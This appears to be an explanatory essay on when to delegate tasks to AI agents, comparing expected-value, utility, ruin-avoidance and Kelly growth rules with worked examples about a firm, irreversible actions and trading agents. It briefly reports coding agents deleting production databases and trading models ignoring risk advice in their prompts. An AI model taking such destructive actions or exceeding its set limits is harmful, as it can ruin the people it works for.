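# Expected value or avoiding ruin: how to decide what to delegate to AI

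## What is being decided, and what counts as ruin?

Delegation to AI means that a person or organization (the delegator) lets an AI system (the delegate) decide or act on their behalf, wholly or within limits. Today the delegate is usually an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a file system, a database, an email account or a payment service over many steps without a person typing each command. Such an agent can save money on nearly every task and still, very rarely, do something from which the delegator cannot recover. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for weighing a steady gain against a rare disaster, and these rules lead to different choices.

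Much writing on AI delegation assumes that the goal is to maximise expected value. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats both the person and the AI as maximisers of expected utility, which is roughly how good the outcomes are on average. It can then be rational to hand decisions to an AI whose aims differ somewhat from the delegator's, provided that the AI is accurate enough or can take on enough problems that the delegator could not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI whose reliability varies from task to task, contains a similar rule, under which a person delegates a task if the expected error is below a threshold. It adds that in practice "a single bad failure can dominate many small gains". The main dispute is whether a rule based on averages gives such a failure the proper weight.

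### Degrees of delegation

People delegating work to AI can usually choose how much control to keep. They can do the work themselves, let the AI advise, approve each action before the AI takes it, approve only certain actions, or let the AI work on its own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation are a later, related scale.

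*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for present-day agents, based on the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside it. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs approval for something consequential, and an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from capability, so designers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. A better model therefore does not determine how much to delegate, though agents tend to get more autonomy in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding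 agent was working alone for longer stretches.

One agent can also operate at several levels of autonomy at once. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. Its main example is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. The system reads charts and compares medication lists on its own, drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign a discharge order. A hospital considering whether to delegate discharge must therefore decide separately for each kind of action.

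### How tasks differ

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it. Three matter most for rare disasters:

- Criticality is the importance of the task and the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong.
- Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible; sending the email, executing a trade or deleting the database is not.
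- Verifiability is the difficulty and cost of checking the result. A machine can check a mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research calls either for a delegate one trusts or for expensive supervision.

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible tasks of low criticality. In health care or critical infrastructure, they would grant access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. The system can reassign a reversible subtask that fails, but it should stop or call a person if the failed subtask is irreversible and critical.

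Harder cases arise when a task has a large routine benefit and a tiny chance of a critical failure. For these, Tomašev and colleagues ask for Pareto optimality, which means choosing an option that no alternative improves on in one respect without being worse in another. This rules out wasteful options, but the delegator needs a further rule to choose between more savings with more danger and fewer savings with less, because each option is better in one respect.

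These characteristics depend on where the AI model is used as well as on the model itself. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly in a live software migration and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow.

### Irreversible actions

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) illustrates the role of cost with a shopping agent for which every step costs one unit, except returning a shipped item, which costs ten. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart for one unit. Once an ordered item has shipped, getting it back into the cart takes a return, a new search and a new addition to the cart, which cost at least twelve units in total.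 The item may sell out before the agent gets it back into the cart, which forces another search. This can happen any number of times, so recovery is possible but its worst-case cost has no upper limit.

For Canonaco and colleagues, whether an action is reversible depends on the recovery budget, and they suggest human approval where no acceptable budget guarantees recovery. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly calls an action irreversible if no compensation for it exists or if compensating would take too many resources.

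*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 software tools that agents use into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. Its draft labels classify 62.1% of the tools as having no effect and 21.5% as irreversible, but these labels are unreliable. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the 73 mismatches moved the tool to a more serious class. The true share of irreversible tools may therefore well be higher.

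Their conditions for full restoration help explain the disagreement. Someone must have recorded the earlier state completely, the person or agent responsible must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. For example, a backup can restore a deleted message, but it can't make people who have read the message forget it. Restoration can also do harm, as in tests on text files where restoring a saved copy erased work that a second person had added after the agent's edit.

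Irreversibility is different from severity. An email sent to the wrong colleague can't be taken back, but it is usually trivial. Organisations take irreversible actions every day and survive nearly all of them.

### Ruin

Ruin is a loss after which the delegator cannot go on, such as bankruptcy, death or the loss of something irreplaceable. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give the example of a gambler who loses an entire fortune and so cannot return to the game. The biological counterpart is the extinction of a species. In mathematical terms, ruin is an absorbing barrier, a point at which a process stops for good, however good its prospects were.

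A loss can be very large without being ruin. Suppose a firm has $2 million of capital and earns $1 million a year. If it loses $1.5 million, it still has $500,000 and can rebuild the rest in eighteen months. If it loses all $2 million, which is only a third more, it goes out of business and loses every later opportunity as well. Whether a loss is ruinous also depends on who bears it. Xu and colleagues note that coding agents have deleted production databases. Such a deletion could put a company without backups out of business, while a company with backups might recover in an afternoon.

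Taleb and colleagues go further. Because total destruction is permanent, they treat its harm as effectively infinite, so no finite gain can justify even a small chance of it and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer applies. They reserve this argument for harm to society or to the living world as a whole, and consider whether an individual should risk everything to be generally a matter of personal preference. A bankrupt firm is ruined in that it cannot continue, but its owners and staff can start again elsewhere, so assigning a finite cost to its failure is at least a reasonable starting point.

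### Risk and ambiguity

Specialists use the word "risk" in several ways, which causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings, including the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. In that sense, a 1-in-5 chance of losing $100 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million are the same risk, $20 each, even though losing $100 is a nuisance and losing $2 million could mean ruin.

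Decision theorists also speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known, as opposed to one under ambiguity, when they are unknown. The philosopher Hansson, in *From the casino to the jungle*, compares risk to a roulette table and ambiguity to a jungle that may contain unknown dangers, and he thinks life is mostly like the jungle. Almost nobody outside a casino knows the odds exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls known probabilities a useful simplification, one that suits a machine part with a long service record much better than a new type of part for which there are only expert estimates. An AI agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months is closer to the new part.

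### The running case

The running example is a firm with $2 million of capital whose AI does 10,000 tasks a year. Each task saves the firm $100 but carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of an irreversible error that would cost the whole $2 million. The firm knows this probability, so it faces risk rather than ambiguity, and errors on different tasks are independent. The firm pays out its savings as they come in, so its capital never grows large enough to absorb an error.

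The expected loss on a single task is $2 million divided by 100,000, or $20. Subtracting that from the $100 saving leaves an average gain of $80 per task.

Now take the tasks together. Let p be the chance of a ruinous error on one task. The firm gets through one task safely with probability 1 − p, and through n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one ruinous error is whatever remains:

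chance of ruin = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.00001 and n = 10,000, this comes to about 9.5% in a year. Over five years, or 50,000 tasks, it is 39%.

| Period | Tasks | Savings if no error occurs | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10,000 | $1 million | 9.5% |
| 5 years | 50,000 | $5 million | 39% |
| 10 years | 100,000 | $10 million | 63% |
| 20 years | 200,000 | $20 million | 86% |

The firm's chance of ruin reaches 50% after about 69,000 tasks, a little under seven years. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product of p and n, so a firm that halves its error rate and doubles its workload faces almost the same risk as before.

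Taleb and colleagues stress that if a fixed chance of ruin is repeated often enough, the probability of ruin approaches 1. An AI ten times as reliable would reduce the firm's yearly chance of ruin to 1%, but over ten years the chance would again be 9.5%. This conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. If the firm could halve the error rate every year, the expected number of ruinous errors over its entire future would be 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ... = 0.2, and the chance of ruin would level off at about 18%.

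Assuming that errors are independent is also a simplification. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier errors help to predict later ones in two collections of agent records. Models that used past incidents predicted new ones better than matched models that ignored them. The evidence is thin, with only 52 incidents in the test portion of one collection, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. If errors cluster, the figures in the table could move either way. For the same average number of errors, clustering leaves more years with none, which lowers the yearly chance of ruin. But a run of small mistakes may also signal that a ruinous one has become more likely, which it could not do if errors were independent.

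### One task or ten thousand

Each task looks worth delegating on its own. The firm gains $80 on average and takes a 1 in 100,000 risk of ruin, which most managers would accept. The last task of the year has the same terms as the first, so a manager who accepted the first has no obvious reason to refuse later ones. But over the year these decisions add up to a bet with a 90.5% chance of saving $1 million and a 9.5% chance of losing the firm. Many managers would reject that bet if they had to decide on it as a whole.

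The arithmetic is correct in both views. The average result for the whole year is still positive, about $761,000. It is less than 10,000 times $80 because ruin cuts off the tasks that would have followed. The two views differ on whether the average is the right basis for the decision.

The expected value rule is to multiply each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Expected utility is the same sum, but with each outcome measured by how much it matters to the chooser, so a large loss can weigh more than its amount in money. The growth rule, best known in the form of the Kelly criterion, is to choose the option that maximises the average logarithmic growth of wealth over repeated bets. Supporters of the ergodicity argument hold that a delegator should judge a gamble by how one player fares over time rather than by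 the average over many players at a single moment. A safety-first rule is to keep the probability of disaster as low as possible, or under a fixed cap, before considering gains. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Neither maximin nor minimax regret requires probabilities.

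## When is expected value enough?

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a delegated task gains the delegator an amount g and has a probability p of a failure that costs L. The average result is g − pL, so the expected value rule is to delegate when

g > p × L

Here g is the gain over the best alternative, such as having an employee do the task. Dividing both sides by p gives the largest loss that the gain can justify, g / p. In the running case this is $100 divided by 1/100,000, or $10 million. The firm stands to lose only $2 million, so the rule favours delegation. If a failed task saves nothing, the threshold is only $100 lower.

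The formula does not include the number of tasks, so the answer is the same for one task as for ten thousand, and even for a firm that keeps delegating until it is ruined. On average, such a firm lasts 100,000 tasks, or ten years, and saves $10 million before losing $2 million. Its owners lose money overall only if the firm is ruined before it has saved $2 million, and the chance of that is 18%.

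### The lost future

Bankruptcy costs the owners the firm's $2 million in capital and whatever the firm would have earned later. If those later earnings are worth more than $8 million, bankruptcy costs more than $10 million in total, and delegation loses money on average.

Suppose the firm's ordinary business would bring in $1 million a year indefinitely, on top of a normal return on its capital. At a 10% annual discount rate, that income is worth $10 million today. Ruin then costs $12 million, so delegating a task saves $100 but carries an expected loss of $120. At a 15% rate, the same income is worth about $6.7 million, and the expected loss falls to $87, which is less than the saving.

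The lost future also includes the savings from later delegation, but these do not change the break-even point. Delegation gains nothing on average at that point, so losing the chance to delegate later does not add to the expected loss.

Expected value and avoiding ruin often appear to conflict because the calculation leaves out the firm's future value. A manager who turns down an average gain of $80 per task may think the firm is worth far more than its capital. Expected value and avoiding ruin really conflict only if the manager has counted everything that ruin would destroy, finds it is worth less than $10 million, and still refuses.

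### Curved utility

Expected utility is one way to explain such a refusal. The utility of an outcome x, written u(x), is how much it matters to the chooser. If u is a straight line, every dollar matters equally, and expected utility ranks the options the same way as expected value. If u is concave, it flattens as wealth grows, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Losing a sum then hurts more than gaining the same sum helps, which makes the chooser averse to risk.

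If utility is the square root of wealth, a firm with $2 million has a utility of about 1,414. Saving $100 by delegating a task adds 0.035, while a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing everything subtracts 0.014, so the firm should still delegate. That risk is now equivalent to losing $40 per task instead of $20, as if ruin cost $4 million. To reject delegation, the firm would need a utility function on which ruin counts as a $10 million loss. Logarithmic utility rules out any chance of losing everything because it falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

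The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out that a concave utility function can represent two different attitudes. One person loves coffee but can't tolerate more than a cup. Another would enjoy every cup equally but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, and expected utility theory can explain either preference only by assigning the second cup less value than the first.

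Risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory, separates the two. It leaves the utility function alone and gives the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities. For a bet with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p² and every dollar matters equally, the expected loss on a task in the running case is $40, the same as with square-root utility. The two methods agree on any bet whose worse outcome leaves the firm with nothing, so we can't tell which one a firm uses from its attitude to ruin alone. They disagree about losses the firm would survive. For example, a firm with square-root utility would accept a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, but a firm that squares its probabilities would refuse it.

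### Many small stakes

An expected-utility maximiser has little reason to fear small losses. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that anyone with a smooth utility function will take a small enough stake in any bet that pays on average. It shows that this near-indifference to risk extends to stakes of hundreds or thousands of dollars. Someone who refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11 must value the dollars just above their present wealth at most 10/11 as much as those just below it. If they refuse the same bet at every level of wealth, the discount compounds, so that a dollar gained when they are $880 richer is worth at most 1/2,000 of a dollar today, which is absurd.

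A similar result holds without the perhaps unrealistic assumption that someone would refuse a bet however rich they became. If a person turns down 50-50 bets to lose $100 or gain $105 only while they have less than $350,000, then at $340,000 they must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. People do refuse small bets, and Rabin attributes this to their habit of judging each bet in isolation and to loss aversion, meaning that they dislike losses more than they like gains.

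Someone who habitually refuses small favorable bets gives up a large gain that would carry little risk when the bets are pooled. One hundred independent 50-50 bets to lose $100 or gain $200 yield $5,000 on average, with a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing money overall. Rabin considers it plainly irrational to refuse the combined bet.

The same holds for an AI whose mistakes are small. If it makes a $2,000 mistake on one task in a hundred, the expected loss is $20 per task, as in the running case. Over 10,000 tasks the AI makes about 100 mistakes, and the firm's net gain for the year almost always falls between $740,000 and $860,000. The firm can therefore treat the average as a forecast. In the running case, the average is similar, but the firm has a 9.5% chance of ruin.

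This depends on the mistakes being independent. If a fault in the model made every task fail in one year out of a hundred, each task would still carry a 1-in-100 chance of a $2,000 mistake, but the bad year would cost $20 million.

### What the axioms ask

The best-known argument for expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived it from a few conditions on preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four:

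- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.

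Anyone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The axioms allow ruin to be arbitrarily bad, as long as its badness is finite. A firm can therefore refuse the running case and still satisfy all four.

An absolute ban on risking ruin violates the continuity axiom, which implies that some chance of ruin is small enough to accept for $100. Taleb and colleagues reject this implication for society as a whole by treating total destruction as infinitely bad. Any rule that considers gains only to break ties between equally safe options also violates the axiom. Arora and colleagues propose a checklist with a similar ban. A project should meet most of six criteria before its designers build an agent. One criterion is a target benefit set in advance, such as cutting hospital discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 cases. Irreversible or high-stakes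 actions rule out an agent, however many criteria the project meets.

Such bans are hard to follow literally, since anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a tiny chance of death. They make more sense as a shortcut for teams that don't trust their estimates of very small probabilities.

Capping the chance of ruin also violates independence. Suppose a firm accepts at most a 1% chance of ruin per year and otherwise maximises expected value. It rejects a year of full delegation, which carries a 9.5% chance of ruin. But it accepts a lottery with a 10% chance of having to delegate everything for the year and a 90% chance of delegating nothing, because the overall chance of ruin is 0.95%. If the lottery results in full delegation, the firm faces the plan it rejected and will want to back out.

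Many people violate independence too, as the economist Maurice Allais showed. Most prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both choices offer a swap of an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and the other 89% is the same either way, so no utility function fits both preferences. People seem to give up expected winnings to remove the last 1% chance of nothing, much as a ruin-averse firm does.

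Some defenders of expected utility reply that ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply ending up with nothing, because it includes regret. Described this way, the choices are consistent with the theory. But if the theory can redescribe any outcome, it no longer rules anything out. Dropping independence also causes problems. Besides the changes of plan just described, it can lead a chooser to refuse free information, and it would be hard to defend a firm that turned down a free test of its AI.

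### Accuracy, alignment and reach

So far we have treated the AI as a machine with a known failure rate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, by Herrmann, Levinstein and three co-authors, deals with an AI that makes choices on the delegator's behalf. Whether to let it choose depends on its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its value alignment (how closely its aims match the delegator's) and its reach (which options and problems it has access to).

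Suppose an AI shares the delegator's aims. The world is in one of two states, a or b, which the delegator thinks are equally likely. One bet wins 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and the other does the reverse, so to the delegator each is worth zero on average. In state a, the AI assigns a probability of 80% to a, and in state b, it assigns 90% to b. Because it considers the true state more likely in both cases, it picks the winning bet without needing to be certain, and delegating is worth 1.

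Handing over every possible decision requires much more. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) compare it to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that a delegator who shares the expert's aims should do this only if they totally trust the expert. Total trust means that, for every quantity and every number t, if the delegator learns that the expert expects the quantity to be at least t, the delegator expects at least t too.

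The condition is stricter if the AI's aims may differ from the delegator's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a delegator can rationally hand over every decision only if, on learning the AI's beliefs and aims, the delegator would agree with how it ranks any two options. Suppose that in one situation the informed delegator would choose x and the AI would choose y. Then a problem can be constructed in which the options differ only in that situation, and delegating it makes the delegator worse off. The argument assumes that such options are always available, so it applies to unlimited delegation and does not rule out handing over a limited set of decisions.

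With a limited set, delegating can make sense even when the delegator and the AI disagree a lot, as a bet on rain shows. A ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the delegator, who puts the chance of rain at 50%, doesn't yet know its price. The AI will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. The delegator thinks these estimates are far too timid, and believes that rain is certain if the AI says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. If the AI said 60% and the ticket were priced at 90 cents, the delegator would want to buy it and the AI would refuse. Even so, in the delegator's view, delegating is never worse than deciding alone. At prices between 40 and 60 cents, the delegator expects the AI to buy exactly when it is going to rain, and at other prices the AI does what the delegator would have done anyway.

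Reach can also make up for imperfect alignment. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes with uncertain payoffs and Bob has access to five, including two that can't lose money. If they choose equally well, Alice averages $0.67 per box and Bob $1.90, so she should let him choose even if he charges a modest fee. In the framework, greater reach can also make outcomes worse, which matters more for ruin. For example, giving a text-drafting assistant write access to a company's database would make it able to delete the database.

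One of the examples is meant to show that a risk-averse delegate can protect the delegator, but its arithmetic supports the opposite conclusion. A box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Bob learns one amount that is not in it before deciding whether to open it. His utility is the square root of a gain, or minus the square root of a loss. A $400 loss therefore counts as −20 and a $225 gain as 15, so Bob gives the loss less weight relative to the gain than the dollar amounts warrant. If he rules out $25, he opens the box and sometimes loses $400, whereas a delegate who maximised expected value would leave it shut. Bob still earns Alice about $23 per box on average, compared with zero if she never opens one, but his $50 fee is larger than that gain.

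Herrmann and colleagues assume that both the delegator and the AI maximise expected utility. They concede that this rarely holds in practice, especially for systems built on neural networks, and offer the framework as a benchmark. A delegator can represent ruin in it as a very large finite loss, but the theorems do not cover a firm that caps its chance of ruin. An extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* also simulates a delegator who learns by trial and error when to delegate, and warns that this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. In the running case, the first error the firm could learn from would put it out of business.

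### Do costlier failures favour agents?

Averages can also lead to a surprising argument for more autonomy. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, compare an agent that carries out a task with a chat assistant that only helps a person do it. For each, they add up the cost of time, the cost of interruptions, and the chance of failure times the average cost of a failure. The agent is the cheaper choice when

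R_agent ≥ R_chat + K / C

where R is reliability (the share of tasks that succeed), K is the agent's extra cost in time and interruptions, and C is the average cost of a failure. If K is $10 and a failure costs $1,000, the agent has to be one percentage point more reliable than chat. If a failure costs $10,000, a tenth of a point is enough. Alpay and Alpay conclude that heavy-tailed failure costs, where a few failures are enormously expensive, favour earlier use of agents.

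This argument is right that reliability is worth more when failures cost more, but its conclusion about tails is weaker, even judged by expected value alone. Suppose that K is $5 and the agent is one percentage point more reliable. The agent is then worth using on any task where a failure would cost at least $500. If a failure would cost $1,000 on every task, the agent is worth using on all of them. If a failure would cost nothing on 99% of tasks and $100,000 on the other 1%, the average cost is the same, but the agent is worth using on only 1% of tasks.

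The argument also depends on the agent being more reliable than chat but slower or more disruptive. Firms often want agents to save time instead, which makes K negative. Costlier failures then weaken the case for the agent. If it saves $10 per task, it can be up to one percentage point less reliable than chat when a failure costs $1,000, but only a tenth of a point less reliable when a failure costs $10,000.

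Now suppose that a failure costs $2 million with either tool, enough to ruin the firm. Chat fails on 2 tasks in 100,000 and the agent on 1, but the agent costs $10 more per task to run. Including that $10, the expected cost per task is $40 with chat and $30 with the agent. The agent also cuts the yearly chance of ruin from 18% to 9.5%. A firm that has to use one or the other should therefore choose the agent, whether it wants to minimize expected cost or avoid ruin.

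That agreement depends on the model's assumption that both tools fail at the same cost. A person using a chat assistant can often catch a bad suggestion before acting on it, while an agent may already have acted. Suppose instead that chat leads to a $2,000 mistake on one task in 100, and the agent to a $2 million mistake on one task in 200,000. If the two otherwise cost the same to run, the agent is $10 cheaper per task on average, or $100,000 a year. But it adds a 4.9% yearly chance of ruin, so a firm that wants to avoid ruin no longer has a case for using the agent earlier. If the firm also counts the future it would lose, the agent can be worse even on average, because its advantage disappears once ruin costs more than $4 million.

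*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* makes its threshold more cautious for high-stakes work by using a high estimate of the AI's error instead of the average one. This guards against an AI that is worse than it looks, but not against a small chance of ruin that the delegator already knows about.

### The St Petersburg game and double or nothing

The oldest objection to expected value concerns enormous gains. In the St Petersburg game, which grew out of a problem Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each length of game adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore pay any price to play, even though the prize is $4 or less three times in four. An earlier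 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the paradox cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's guess that few people would pay even $25.

One response is that no bank could pay the larger prizes. If the bank has $10 billion, the game is worth only about $34. But the puzzle is about what the rule would recommend if the prizes were available, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes versions that need no bank, such as ones where the prizes are pleasurable experiences.

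The mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed two better answers in 1728: that money stops mattering beyond some amount, such as 20 million coins, or that utility grows with the square root of money. The second makes his version of the game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4 coins and so on, worth about 2.9 coins. Two centuries later, Karl Menger showed that concave utility alone does not solve the problem. If the prizes grow fast enough that each has twice the utility of the last, expected utility is infinite again.

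Bounded utility blocks this by capping how much any outcome can matter, which is why the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended it. It also fits the continuity axiom, which rules out infinitely valuable prizes. Critics reply that anyone facing a game of infinite value has grounds to reject the axiom, and that some goods, such as days in heaven, may not lose value as they add up.

Repeated double-or-nothing bets are closer to the problem of ruin. Suppose a firm can repeatedly stake all its money on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 1.2, so a firm that maximises expected value will bet again every time. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is about six times what it started with, but it has only a 0.6% chance of still being in business, and it is certain to be ruined eventually if it never stops betting.

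A ceiling on utility eventually stops a firm from betting, but the firm may be ruined first. Suppose a firm has $2 million and values each dollar equally up to $16 million, but places no value on money beyond that. It will keep betting until it reaches $16 million, which takes three wins in a row, and it has a 78% chance of being ruined along the way. A firm with square-root utility, which has no ceiling, refuses the first bet, because a 60% chance of 1.41 times its present utility is worth only 85% of what it already has. A firm's protection from ruin depends on how sharply its utility function curves at its present wealth, and a ceiling far above that wealth adds little.

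The running case is less risky than double or nothing because the firm pays out its savings as they come in, so a later error can't erase them. If the firm reinvested them, each error would put all its earlier gains at risk.

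## How much exposure does growth maximisation allow?

When a gambler or a firm reinvests its winnings, gains and losses compound. A 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the starting wealth, although the two percentages average zero. The growth rule is therefore based on how fast wealth compounds. It is mainly used to decide how much to stake on a favourable bet, whereas the break-even rule only determines whether to take it.

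### Deriving the Kelly criterion

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. The wire is noisy, so some of the results are wrong. A gambler who stakes everything on every game loses it all the first time a result is wrong.

Suppose instead that the gambler stakes the same fraction f of current wealth on each bet. The bets pay even money, and the gambler wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after W wins and L losses

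wealth = starting wealth × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Over many bets the share of wins approaches p, so the average growth per bet approaches

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + q × ln(1 − f)

This is the expected logarithm of the factor by which one bet multiplies wealth. As f rises, wins add to growth at the rate p / (1 + f) and losses reduce it at the rate q / (1 − f). Growth is highest where the two rates are equal, at f = p − q. If a winning bet pays b dollars per dollar staked, the best fraction is (bp − q) / b.

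Kelly chose the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and made no assumption about how much the gambler values money.

An AI trader that wins even-money bets 60% of the time maximises its long-run growth by staking 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%, of its wealth on each bet. The table shows wealth after 100 bets as a multiple of the starting amount. Half of all such traders would end up above the median.

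| Stake | Growth per bet | Median wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 83 million |

At a 40% stake, the median trader loses about a fifth of its money, while a few exceptional winning streaks raise the average to 2,200 times the starting amount. Staking everything gives the highest average, but it amounts to the repeated double-or-nothing bets described earlier, which almost always end in ruin within ten rounds.

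Growth reaches zero at a stake of about 39%. At higher stakes, wealth almost surely shrinks towards zero even though every bet is favourable, as Thorp (2006) explains in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*.

Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) proved that the rule has two long-run advantages. As a gambler's target wealth grows, no other strategy is expected to reach it sooner. And a gambler who follows the rule gains a lead that grows without limit over one who keeps using a different strategy.

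### From stakes to exposure

A delegator's stake is the amount the AI can lose before someone steps in. The delegator can set it through a budget, an account limit or the share of assets that the agent can touch. The limit has to cover all the agent's open bets combined. If the trader above places five independent bets of 20% each before any of them settles, it has a 1% chance of losing everything. The limit also has to shrink after losses, because a fixed dollar amount becomes a larger share of what remains.

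With two agents, the best stake for each depends on whether their bets are independent. Thorp's formula for two simultaneous bets gives about 19% of wealth on each if the bets are independent and each has a 60% chance of winning. But if both agents run on the same model and make the same bets, they are in effect placing one bet, and the best stake is 10% of wealth each.

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with such limits that trades on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Ordinary software outside the language model caps each trade, the total exposure, and the exposure to contracts on the same event. The paper cites an earlier test, Prediction Arena, in which six language models each traded $10,000 for 57 days and all lost between 16% and 31%. The models often failed to follow advice about risk in their prompts, and only hard-coded controls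 held, such as a 15% cap on any one market.

Letting a model choose its own stakes can increase the risk of ruin. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compared fixed $10 bets with bets that six models could set anywhere from $5 to $100. Bankruptcy rates across the models ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from 5% to 72% with variable ones. The higher maximum accounts for some of this difference, since a $100 bet can lose more than a $10 bet whoever chooses it. Either way, the results are a reason for delegators to cap the stakes themselves.

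Being able to code the formula is not enough either. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models available in early 2026 a simulated season of English football to bet on and told them to maximise the long-term growth of their money. Each model played the season five times. In 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly criterion but never used it when placing bets. One of these runs ended with an accidental bet of 98% of the remaining money on a single match.

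### The running case

The firm in the running case pays out its savings, which according to Kelly changes the problem. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximise expected value, because a loss costs him one dollar and he gets another the following week. The firm has no such allowance, so if it loses its capital, nobody replaces it.

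To apply the growth rule, suppose that the firm starts reinvesting its savings. Let s be the share of capital that an error destroys. Delegating the first task then increases growth if

0.99999 × ln(1 + 100 / 2,000,000) + 0.00001 × ln(1 − s) > 0

The first term is almost exactly 0.00005, so the loss is acceptable as long as −ln(1 − s) is less than 5. The break-even value of s is 1 − e^(−5), or about 99.3%.

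The next table converts the logarithmic penalty back into dollars per task, for comparison with the $100 saving.

| Share of capital lost | Expected loss per task | Loss as the growth rule weighs it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10.00 | $14 |
| 90% | $18.00 | $46 |
| 99% | $19.80 | $92 |
| 99.9% | $19.98 | $138 |
| 100% | $20.00 | infinite |

The growth rule therefore allows the firm to risk an error that would cost 99% of its capital and leave it with $20,000. A firm of this size probably couldn't pay its staff for a month with that, so in practice it would be ruined. Nearly all of the rule's protection is against losing the last 1% of wealth, so it protects only weakly against losses that are almost total.

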